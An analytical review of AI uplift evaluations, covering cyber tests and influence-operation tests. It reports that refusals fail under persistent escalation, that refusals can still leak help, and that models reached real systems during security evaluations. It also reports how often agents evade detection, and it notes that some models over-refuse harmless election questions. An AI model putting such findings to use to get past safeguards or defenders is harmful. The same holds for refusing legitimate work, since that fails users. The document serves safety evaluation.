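The largest comparison of people with and without AI comes from Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests and sells security training. In November 2025 it held a 72-hour contest of 36 challenges. The analysis covers 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision. About 73% of the AI-assisted teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the human teams.

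Reports of the contest disagree about which teams benefited from AI. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) states the opposite conclusion in its title. Both draw on the same figures but emphasise different ones. AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of human teams overall, but only 1.7 times among the top 5%, which suggests that weaker teams gained more. However, the best AI-assisted teams were about four times as fast as the best human teams, while the weaker AI-assisted teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human ones.

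The solve rates leave open the possibility that AI helped weaker teams more in proportion but stronger teams more in absolute terms. Among the top teams, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and those without it solved 16%, a gain of 11 percentage points. Across all teams, a ratio of 3.2 would be a smaller gain in percentage points if the average team without AI solved less than 5% of the challenges. The speed figures are also hard to interpret, because a team with AI may take longer on average simply because it solves harder challenges.

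None of these figures can show how AI affected a given team's performance, because teams chose whether to use it, and those with agents may have been more skilled or better funded. Teams were ranked by their results in the contest, so low-ranked teams were not necessarily novices. The top 5% of the AI-assisted teams is only six teams.

A smaller study gives better evidence about skill. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues studied reverse engineering, or working out what a program does without its original source code. Attackers use it to find weaknesses, and defenders use it to understand malicious software. The researchers gave 24 experts and 24 novices two programs to analyse. Each person had a language model built into the analysis software for one of the two programs, chosen at random. Participants then wrote up how each program worked, and the researchers graded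 their understanding.

The model raised the novices' comprehension by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level. The experts improved very little, and some did worse because the model reported weaknesses that did not exist. The model was most useful for recognising standard algorithms, which participants identified up to 2.4 times as fast. Much of the other information it added, such as suggested names for parts of the program, was unhelpful more often than not. The novices were not complete beginners, since the researchers had looked for people who had already used language models for this kind of work. Understanding a program is only one part of an attack, so doubling comprehension would not necessarily double successful break-ins.

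The studies differ a good deal in the help they offered and in how people came to receive it.

| Study | Kind of help | Did chance decide who had AI? | Less skilled people | More skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Chatbot | No, everyone used it second | 22% more phases | 6% fewer phases |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Chatbots | Yes | 18 points more finished the easiest chain | 5 points more |
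| Basque and colleagues | Model inside an analysis tool | Yes, for one task of two | Comprehension up 98% | Almost no change |
| Hack The Box | Supervised agents | No, teams chose | 3.2 times the solve rate, all teams | 1.7 times, top 5% |
| Yu and colleagues | Coding agent | Yes, within pairs | No novices took part | 2.5 times the score |

In the first four rows, less skilled people gained more, at least in proportion. None of these results is strong on its own, but they agree. This may be partly because many of the tasks were easy. Meta's practice computers came from the three lowest of ten difficulty grades, and RAND's figures for the two tiers come from its easiest chain, so the more skilled participants had less room to improve. Yu and colleagues set a much harder task. Most experienced people failed to reach the protected network unaided, and experienced people gained a great deal from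 help.

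## What can models do when they attack test systems alone?

Developers and government institutes now judge a new model's cyber risk mostly by AI-alone tests, in which the model does the whole task. They do so because the user's skill matters much less once an agent can carry out an entire attack. AI-alone tests are also much quicker than trials with people, since a tester can run an agent a dozen times within a week. RAND's follow-up with an agent was a test of this kind.

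The user still has to supply a few things, including access to a capable model that will cooperate. An open-weight model may be enough. For AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, testers ran two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and safeguards hardly hindered the testers. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, concludes that a small set of closed models are no longer the only ones that can break into weakly defended company networks unaided.

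The user also needs a little money. At the developers' listed prices, one long attempt at an AISI test network cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. The user also has to choose a target and want to attack it. In AISI's first tests of whole networks, the agent started with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

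An AI-alone test measures uplift only indirectly. If the user only has to state a goal, the agent's success rate is a fair estimate of what the user could do with it, but what the user could do without it has to be estimated separately. Suppose an agent breaks into 60% of test networks. The uplift ratio is about 60 for novices who would break into 1% on their own, but 1 for a professional team that would also break into 60% and would only save time by using the agent.

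*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* separates tests in which the AI is the primary operator of an attack from tests of single skills, and suggests that the single-skill tests can precisely measure what a user gains. This overstates what those tests show, because a model's score on a hacking challenge is not compared with what the user could do alone.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

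Capture-the-flag challenges have the simplest scoring. The model passes an attempt if it returns the hidden string, and its score is the share of attempts it passes. Nobody has to judge the quality of the work, but a model that nearly solves a challenge gets the same zero as one that makes no progress.

AISI has 96 such tasks and uses 70 of them to compare models over time. Of the 70, 18 suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst. Another 25 require one to three years of security experience, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten. A model that passes the hardest tasks gives a data analyst some skills that usually take a decade to acquire, while one that passes only the easiest adds little to what the analyst can already do.

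Until April 2025 no model had completed any of AISI's expert-level tasks. A year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. But each task tests only one skill, whereas an intruder has to combine dozens of actions across several machines without losing track of the plan.

### Exploit benchmarks

An exploit benchmark starts from a real software flaw, and many such tests give partial credit to a model that gets partway to a working attack. ExploitBench covers 41 browser flaws and has 16 checkable steps. Its two main figures are the highest tier of success a model reaches on each flaw in three tries and the average number of steps it completes over all tries. The difference between the two can be large. If tries were independent, a model that fully succeeds in a third of them would succeed at least once in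 three tries about 70% of the time. The best result matters more if an attacker can keep trying, and the average matters more if the first failure gives the attacker away.

Partial credit also helps to tell models apart. In the ExploitBench results that Anthropic published in May 2026, every language model tested could reach or trigger the flaws, so a test that stopped there would not have separated them. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onwards had made any further progress towards taking control.

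Another Anthropic test uses flaws in version 147 of the Firefox browser that an authorised programme had found and disclosed. With its cyber filters off, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98.0% of trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5 and 52.4% for Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 also did much better than Opus 5 on ExploitBench, ExploitGym and OSS-Fuzz, another of Anthropic's cyber tests.

Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as success. *Firefox 147*, an online summary of the test in Anthropic's April 2026 system card, gives overall success rates of 84% for Mythos Preview and 15.2% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic then removed the two easiest flaws. Mythos Preview still had some success in 85.2% of trials, but it gained full control in only 4.4%, and Opus 4.6 fell to 7.6%. Mythos Preview was far ahead of the older model on either count, but its 85.2% and 4.4% come from the same trials, and a reader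 who saw only one of those figures would be misled.

These benchmarks give the model a flaw to exploit, but finding flaws is a separate skill. A model that can only exploit known flaws mainly endangers organisations that are slow to install updates, while one that can also find unknown flaws endangers those that update promptly too.

### AISI's first two ranges

Cyber ranges test whether a model can carry out an entire attack. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four segments. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to full takeover. AISI built weaknesses into the network to make this possible. It counts how many steps a model completes and how many runs end with all 32 completed.

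*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's paper on its ranges, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o, the oldest, averaged 1.7 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the newest, averaged 9.8. The best single run reached step 22 of 32, but AISI estimated that those 22 steps would take a human expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the full attack. These estimates are rough, and AISI has since raised the figure for the full attack to 20 hours.

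More computing power per attempt takes a model further. AISI measures it in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens produced gains of up to 59%, and progress was roughly log-linear, meaning that every tenfold increase in tokens added about the same number of steps:

steps ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens and 16 with 100 million, a gain of about 6 steps from a tenfold increase in tokens. If that pattern continued, it would need several hundred times more than 100 million tokens to average all 32 steps. At about $85 per 100 million tokens, each attempt would cost more than $30,000. This is a long extrapolation, and a single step that the model could not do at all would stop it regardless of spending. Buying more tokens requires no particular technical skill, as the AISI paper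 points out. A novice can therefore make up for a weaker model, up to a point, by spending more.

In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts with the limit still at 100 million tokens. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18, more than Opus 4.6 usually completed. It did not finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came before the industrial equipment, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

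AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. The increase from 3 to 6 successes on The Last Ones could easily be luck. The first completions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement. A result for one version of a model can therefore go out of date before the next model is announced.

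In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It concluded that the model's skill at exploiting flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear. This partly contradicts sceptics who thought Anthropic had exaggerated the model's danger because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, for example, the same as the early version of Mythos Preview. Several of the comparisons used that early version, and on others both models scored too close to the maximum to show a real gap.

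### Zero Energy

AISI's next range, Zero Energy, was much harder. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it to simulate the network of an invented company doing sensitive commercial research. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network follows many standard defensive practices. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route for a model to find, so nobody knew for certain that one existed.

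On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy. AISI tested both with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Range | Model | Runs finished successfully |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
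| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

A twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, might have done better with more time, more tokens or different prompts, according to the account of AISI's findings in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

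The fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve runs, which headlines favoured, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median was 15.4 hours and $168, which is still very little for breaking into a company. Some coverage contrasted the five hours with the five months AISI had spent building the range, but the comparison means little because building a range and attacking it are different tasks.

How the models got in seems to have surprised AISI more than their speed. Both Astra models treated the network as an open research problem, forming hypotheses, testing them, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen a model do this in its ranges before. It thinks the results support OpenAI's decision to rate both models Critical for cybersecurity.

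GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate of about 78% or higher, so it is reliable on this network. But every attempt was on the same network, Zero Energy. If Zero Energy happens to contain an oversight that suits these models, every run could exploit it, and the score would be weak evidence of how they would do against another company's network. AISI also can't quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

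AISI also misconfigured the range, which gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than it had intended. They had no login details, but they effectively began as an intruder who already had some access to the network. The result is therefore good evidence about moving through a well-built network, but much weaker evidence about breaking in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

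Zero Energy also differed from a real company in ways that didn't clearly make it easier or harder to attack. It was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to explore but also fewer ways in and no employees to trick. The models had no internet access. This was a sensible precaution, given that models from four companies had reached real systems during security evaluations over the summer, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

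AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because passing a test does not show the limit of a model's ability. That description is fair only for this environment, because a model that never failed in Zero Energy might still fail on a live network.

### Irregular's assessment of GPT-6 Astra

Irregular, the security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, used its own tests. The largest, FrontierCyber, has 226 challenges that use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no deliberately planted flaws. Each challenge gives the model an objective that Irregular can verify. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of these challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also ran CyScenarioBench, a set of ten long attack scenarios, and 22 "atomic" challenges that each cover one well-defined task.

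| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic: network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic: vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic: evasion | 51% | 52% |

Irregular grouped the FrontierCyber challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate. Astra did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about equally well at all three lower levels. Experts can be quite wrong about what is hard for a model, and this is a problem for anyone who wants to define a danger threshold by difficulty.

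Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products, including a database system and an up-to-date mobile device. It also took control of the part of a common browser that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had disabled one of the browser's protective layers, so the attack would not have fully compromised the browser in its normal configuration.

Irregular concludes that offensive use of Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the abilities it observed did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This seems to conflict with AISI's result and with OpenAI's own evidence of working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Part of the conflict is probably over what "hardened" means. Zero Energy is hardened in the sense that a team of experts followed good practice and reviewed the design, which is more than many companies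 do. Irregular's targets include individual products whose makers have spent years closing off attacks. A model could well beat a system like Zero Energy and fail against those products. The three organisations may also have given the model different amounts of time and help. Until testers agree on what "hardened" means, they should name the target when they claim that a model can or can't beat hardened targets.

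### How quickly the tests wear out

Saturation is now a serious problem for cyber tests. AISI uses its short tasks to estimate a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, that the model can complete with a given reliability. It estimated 16 minutes at 80% reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, which means almost sixfold growth a year instead of almost threefold.

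AISI's tasks are now too short to find the length at which Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 begin to fail. Only six tasks in its suite would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take twelve. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well once AISI removed its limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

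AISI keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens for this reason, while acknowledging that it understates what the models can do. The limit makes sense for comparing this year's models with last year's, but not for deciding whether a model is dangerous, because an attacker doesn't have to stop there.

Exploit benchmarks have also stopped distinguishing between models. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on that model's results, reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. The newer flaws may have been harder, or Astra may have learned about the older ones in training, since people publish explanations and sample code for flaws that have been public for a while. If Astra had learned about them, the old benchmark was overstating the model's skill even before scores reached the maximum.

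Zero Energy had the shortest useful life. AISI had expected it to stay challenging for some time, but models solved it the first time AISI used it. Five months is a lot of work to build a range that lasts for one round of testing, although that round did distinguish GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors.

Testers can still learn a little from a saturated test by comparing speed and cost. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429, while GPT-6.2 Astra's was nearly three times as fast and cost well under half as much. These differences matter to an attacker with many targets, but they don't show which harder networks the newer model could now beat, which a company would want to know before its next release. A saturated test can still establish that a model is dangerous, but it can't give early warning because scores can't rise any further.

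### The missing defender

Nobody tried to stop the attack in any of AISI's published range tests. The Last Ones had no active defenders and little defensive software, and models faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. In April AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to incidents. Zero Energy has automated security controls, but no security team watched the network. The results therefore can't show whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access once somebody noticed it.

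Repeated attempts help an attacker less when a network has defenders. If a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts on an undefended network, it has about a 97% chance of getting in at least once in ten tries. But if each failure has an even chance of alerting defenders, who then shut the attacker out for good, an equally skilled model has only about a 46% chance of ever getting in, however many tries the attacker is willing to make.

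The available evidence suggests that models are worse at staying hidden than at getting in. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that in March 2026 the NCSC described their attacks as noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which introduces a set of openly available ranges, tested agents against defensive software on the target machines. The agents sometimes got past it, but they left warning signals, varied a lot between runs and struggled with long sequences of actions after the initial break-in. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on Irregular's evasion tasks, compared with 51% for its predecessor, although it improved on almost everything else.

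That last result is the most informative, because it comes from one of the models that beat Zero Energy. The other two findings predate both Astra models, and how models behaved in March offers little reassurance about models in December. Noisy behavior in a test may also be weak evidence that a model can't be stealthy. An agent that isn't penalized for triggering alarms has no reason to be quiet, and it might behave differently if the user told it to avoid detection.

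Speed could matter as much as stealth. A security team has most of a day to notice an attack that takes 15 hours, but a five-hour attack can start after the staff go home and finish before they return. Many small organisations have no one watching at any hour, so a test range without defenders is fairly realistic for them. The NCSC's response to the Zero Energy results, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warns that progress in AI changes the risk calculation for all organisations, not only poorly protected ones.

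Testers who can't afford human defenders could start by recording every alert that a run would have triggered and publishing the count next to the success rate. They could also use another model as the defender. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* already uses repeated rounds of attack and defence between AI systems to find ways of strengthening a target. A test range built this way might also stay useful for longer, since its defences could improve along with the attackers.

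## Can models write misinformation and run influence campaigns?

The success of propaganda depends on how it affects people's thinking, so testers can't confirm it by checking whether a model retrieved a hidden string, as they can in some hacking tests. Instead, they measure things that come before any effect on the public. Some tests check whether a model refuses to write false content, and others measure how convincing the content is and how little it costs to produce. The newest tests put an agent on simulated social media to see whether it can run a whole *influence operation*, a coordinated and deceptive effort to change public opinion or behaviour.

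### Refusing election requests

Anthropic tests refusals with 600 prompts based on how people talk to Claude about elections. Half break the company's rules, for example by asking for election misinformation, and half are legitimate, such as requests for campaign material. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 handled 100% of the prompts appropriately and Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 99.8%. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 99.67% on the harmful half, or one bad answer in 300.

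The legitimate half is there because a model could get a perfect score on the harmful half by refusing to discuss elections at all. Some models have come close to that. For *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2025), Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues gave 13 models 2,200 malicious prompts about British politics and 50 harmless ones. Most models broadly complied with the malicious prompts, and the few that refused them also refused harmless questions about elections.

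Scores fall when the user persists. In July 2026 Anthropic added a test of twelve scenarios in which a simulated user escalates the request over several turns. Each scenario is run ten times, for a total of 120 conversations. Mythos 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 90% of them, and other recent Claude models scored between 88% and 93%. The differences between models mean little, since the lowest and highest scores came from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. But a 10% failure rate is much higher than one in 300. If attempts were independent, someone who tried three times would get at least one bad response about 27% of the time.

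Refusals are also less reliable when the model operates a computer. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.7% of the 112 harmful computer tasks Anthropic gave it, which included surveillance, large-scale abuse, and producing and distributing harmful content.

Even a refusal can contain some help, which a tester who only counts refusals would miss. One user repeatedly asked Mythos 5.1 for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept declining but described how someone could put such a list together. Opus 5 sometimes explained its refusal to help with coordinated fake posting in so much detail that the user could have learned what platforms look for.

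These tests don't measure uplift, because they have no human participants or control group. They also don't show how well Claude would write propaganda if someone bypassed its training.

People can also get much of the same help through permitted requests. Anthropic wants Claude to argue either side of a political question equally well, and checks this with 1,350 pairs of opposing prompts. Without added instructions, Mythos 5.1 refused only 2.1% of the political prompts. It is legitimate to ask for a persuasive essay against a new tax, but the essay becomes part of an influence operation when someone posts it under false names, and the conversation with the model may never show that.

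Propagandists have also used Claude, despite its near-perfect score. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists influence operations among the misuse of its models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

### Is the text better, or only cheaper?

In 2021, Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology tested GPT-3 on six kinds of disinformation work for *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. GPT-3 was the successor to GPT-2, which OpenAI had been reluctant to release in 2019. It was very good at producing many short messages on one theme, such as climate change denial, with little human help, and reasonably good at rewriting news articles to fit a chosen slant. To test persuasion, the researchers had it write messages on two foreign policy questions, picked the best ones and showed them to survey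 respondents. Opposition to sanctions on China was twice as common among people who had read five short messages against them as among people who had read none.

That is a large effect, but people had chosen the messages, so it came from a person and a model together. The comparison was also with reading nothing, so it can't show whether GPT-3 wrote better messages than a human propagandist would have.

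Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared propaganda written by GPT-3 with propaganda from real campaigns in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns linked to Russia or Iran and had GPT-3 write new articles making the same points. They then asked 8,221 Americans whether they agreed with an article's main claim.

| What people read | Share who agreed with the claim |
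|---|---|
| No article | 24.4% |
| Article by GPT-3 | 43.5% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |

GPT-3's articles raised agreement by 19.1 points, about 83% of the 23-point increase from the original propaganda articles. When a person improved the instructions or discarded the weaker articles, GPT-3 could match the originals under some conditions.

The uplift in this experiment depends on who uses the model. A government that already employs competent writers wouldn't become more persuasive, because its own articles did slightly better than the model's. Someone who can't write fluent English might gain a great deal, but Goldstein and colleagues didn't test this by having unskilled people write propaganda with and without the model. They also asked for people's views straight after reading, and the survey had people read articles they might scroll past at home.

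More recent experiments suggest that models write propaganda about as well as people do. Williams and colleagues had 2,340 people judge whether election disinformation came from a person or a model. Content from almost every model released since 2022 passed as human more than half the time, and content from several models passed more often than content written by people. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies, which found AI about as persuasive as people on average. Results varied widely with the model, the topic and whether the AI held a conversation or wrote a single message. The newest models seem to have an advantage in conversation.

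A single message may not be much more persuasive when a more powerful model writes it. In another study from 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 24 models of very different sizes write 720 messages on ten American political issues, then tested the messages on 25,982 people. The leading models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller, and the larger models' advantage seemed to come just from writing coherently and staying on topic, which almost any current model can do. A developer that tested a new model this way would probably get much the same result as for its last one, so this kind of test is close to saturation too.

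The remaining uplift is mostly in cost and volume. In 2023 Musser modelled this in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*. A simplified version, leaving out the fee for the model, needs only two quantities. Let r be the cost of having a person check one piece of the model's writing, and p the share of pieces that are good enough to use. Then:

cost per usable piece = r / p

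Suppose a propagandist takes eight minutes to write a post and two minutes to check one written by a model. If a quarter of the model's posts are usable, the propagandist spends eight minutes checking for each usable post and saves no time. If 90% are usable, each takes about 2.2 minutes, a saving of 72%. Musser similarly estimated that a model would save money once about 25% of its output was usable, and that a highly reliable one could cut the cost of content by up to 70%. He also found that monitoring by a model's developer would do little to raise a propagandist's costs when open-weight models were available.

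Generating articles with a language model now costs very little. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model. A thousand articles of about 750 words would take roughly a million tokens, or $40, plus the cost of any reasoning tokens. Fable would presumably refuse an openly malicious request, but many cheaper models exist. Paying someone $15 an hour to spend two minutes checking each article would cost $500, so checking now accounts for most of the expense.

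*Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues at Clemson University, 2025) provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. It compared articles that a Russian-linked website published before and after the site began using AI. Afterwards, the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found them no less persuasive. Other things at the site may also have changed, so AI may not account for all of the extra output. Still, the finding of much more text at about the same quality fits the experiments.

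In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether these campaigns influence public opinion.

### A campaign on simulated platforms

An agent that could check its own posts and manage the accounts would do most of the work still left to people. Anthropic first tested for this ability before it launched Mythos Preview in April 2026 and has since changed the test considerably.

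In the current version, the agent has to run a campaign lasting several weeks in a simulation of several social media platforms. It has tools for getting accounts, posting, and tracking how well its posts do. The simulation includes obstacles such as account bans and limits on how much the agent can do in a given time, so an agent that can only follow a fixed plan should do badly.

Anthropic uses two scenarios. In the *voter suppression* scenario, a user tells the agent to reduce turnout and enthusiasm for a particular candidate by faking grassroots opinion. In the *domestic polarisation* scenario, the agent has to find divisions between groups in a society and inflame them with emotional messages tailored to each group's culture. Each scenario has three difficulty levels, which differ in the number of false personas, the platforms involved and the length of the campaign. The agent attempts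 each level eight times, for 48 runs per model. Anthropic scores each run out of 32 on how well the agent carried out the campaign, and reports the median score of the eight runs at the hardest level.

The models are helpful-only versions, because the finished ones refuse both tasks. These are the scores from Anthropic's July and September system cards:

| Helpful-only model | Voter suppression (of 32) | Domestic polarisation (of 32) |
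|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 29.5 | 28.5 |

Mythos 5.1 scored about five points higher than Mythos 5 in each scenario, reaching 92% and 89% of the maximum. Three weeks later, Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5.5 was more capable than Opus 5 at the same task and slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1.

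A median doesn't show how much the runs varied. With eight runs, a median of 29.5 means that at least four scored 29.5 or more, but the other four could have scored much lower. A propagandist who can retry would care most about the best runs, while one with a single chance before an election would want to know how often the agent fails badly. Publishing all eight scores would show both.

The test also has no human baseline. AISI estimates how long an expert would need to complete its cyber ranges, but Anthropic doesn't say what an experienced team of propagandists, or a novice with ordinary tools, would score out of 32. Anthropic treats a higher score as a sign of greater potential uplift. That is plausible, since few novices could run a campaign of this size alone, but the score by itself doesn't show how much a user gains from the model.

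These scores also can't be compared directly with the results from April, when Anthropic reported the average share of 70 criteria that a model met in each scenario. The helpful-only version of Mythos Preview met 59.5% for voter suppression and 42.1% for polarisation, compared with 54.4% and 33.7% for Opus 4.6. With its safety training, Mythos Preview scored close to zero because it generally refused from the start.

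In July Anthropic made the simulation more realistic and rewrote the marking scheme. Getting an account became harder, the agent could read replies to its posts, and in some runs the user changed the campaign's objective halfway through. The difficulty levels now varied the size of the campaign instead of the obstacles on the platforms. Anthropic also increased the number of runs from three to eight. The April score of 59.5% can't be compared with the September score of 92%, because the scale changed and no model appears in both the April results and the later ones, which would be needed to convert between the scales.

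### Was "inconclusive" the right answer?

Mythos 5.1's scores fell within the range that Anthropic associates with Tier 2, its higher threshold for manipulation. Among other things, Tier 2 requires that a model run a deceptive operation almost unaided. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, because the model performed at or near the highest level the simulation can measure and because the campaign's targets were users played by Claude rather than real people.

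Saturation alone is a poor reason to doubt the result, because a high score on a saturated test still shows that a model did what the test required. It would justify doubt only if the test were so easy that a model well short of Tier 2 could also score 29 out of 32. Anthropic may well believe this, since it says the test no longer clearly separates levels of ability near the threshold. But in that case it set the Tier 2 range too low, which is as much a problem as the test's ceiling.

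The simulated audience is a much better reason, since part of the Tier 2 definition concerns the trust and lasting beliefs of real people. Simulated users may also be a particularly bad substitute here, because Claude runs both the agent and the users. The agent might choose arguments that tend to persuade Claude, and the simulated users might respond to them more readily than a real audience would.

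But this argument covers only half of the definition. The other half is running a campaign from start to finish with little human oversight, which a simulation can test reasonably well and which the 32 points mostly measure. Calling the result "inconclusive" therefore makes the finding sound weaker than it was. Anthropic could have reported that the model seemed to meet the operational part of Tier 2 and that the part about people remained untested. It comes close to this when it says that the helpful-only model demonstrated the operational ability to run influence campaigns.

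The part about people may also require too much. Jackson and Hendrix (2026) introduce *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, an interview with two Clemson researchers, by writing that Russia's influence operations now rarely try to change what people believe and instead try to change what they talk about. A model could be very useful for that kind of campaign without building a relationship with anybody or changing any belief for long, so it wouldn't reach Tier 2. Simulated users can't show what real people would talk about either, so measuring that instead wouldn't fix the simulation.

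Anthropic was readier to draw conclusions from the same test in July, when it judged that Opus 5, which scored 23.5 and 26.0, remained well below the ability needed to run an autonomous operation. In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5, and Anthropic declined to conclude that it had that ability. In the polarisation scenario, Mythos 5.1 was in the Tier 2 range with a score only 2.5 points above that of Opus 5. Anthropic treated the use of simulated users as a reason to doubt the higher score but apparently not the lower one.

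Testing agents on simulated platforms is defensible if the simulation is easier than the real world. An agent that can't keep a campaign going in the simulation is unlikely to manage on real platforms, where professional security teams look for fake accounts, though success in the simulation doesn't show that it would succeed on real ones. The simulated platforms seem likely to be easier, but it is less certain that the simulated audience is easier to influence than a real one.

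Even if the defence works, it means the test can clear a model but can never show that one is dangerous. Once models score too high to be cleared, the test can't support any decision, and the company has to choose what to assume about them. OpenAI faced a similar choice over cyberattacks in August 2026 and tightened its controls because it could not rule out its Critical level. By that standard, a score in the Tier 2 range would count as Tier 2 until a better test showed otherwise.

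Caution is less urgent here than for cyberattacks, because an influence campaign takes weeks, which gives platforms and investigators time to find it. The finished Mythos 5.1 also refused to run the campaigns, and Anthropic keeps the weights private. Treating the model as Tier 2 on weak evidence could also do harm, for instance if stricter filters blocked legitimate political work.

However, the refusals are not very robust. The finished model failed in about 10% of persistent conversations about elections, and a real propagandist would not announce a voter suppression campaign in the opening message. Fable 5.1's extra filters are not meant for elections, though Anthropic does use automated classifiers and a team of investigators to look for political abuse. Anthropic also said in September that it was strengthening its protections while it developed a new test. That is a reasonable response,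 but Anthropic gave no date and did not commit to what it would do by default if the test came late. Without a deadline or a default, an inconclusive result has much the same effect as a reassuring one.

### What a better test would need

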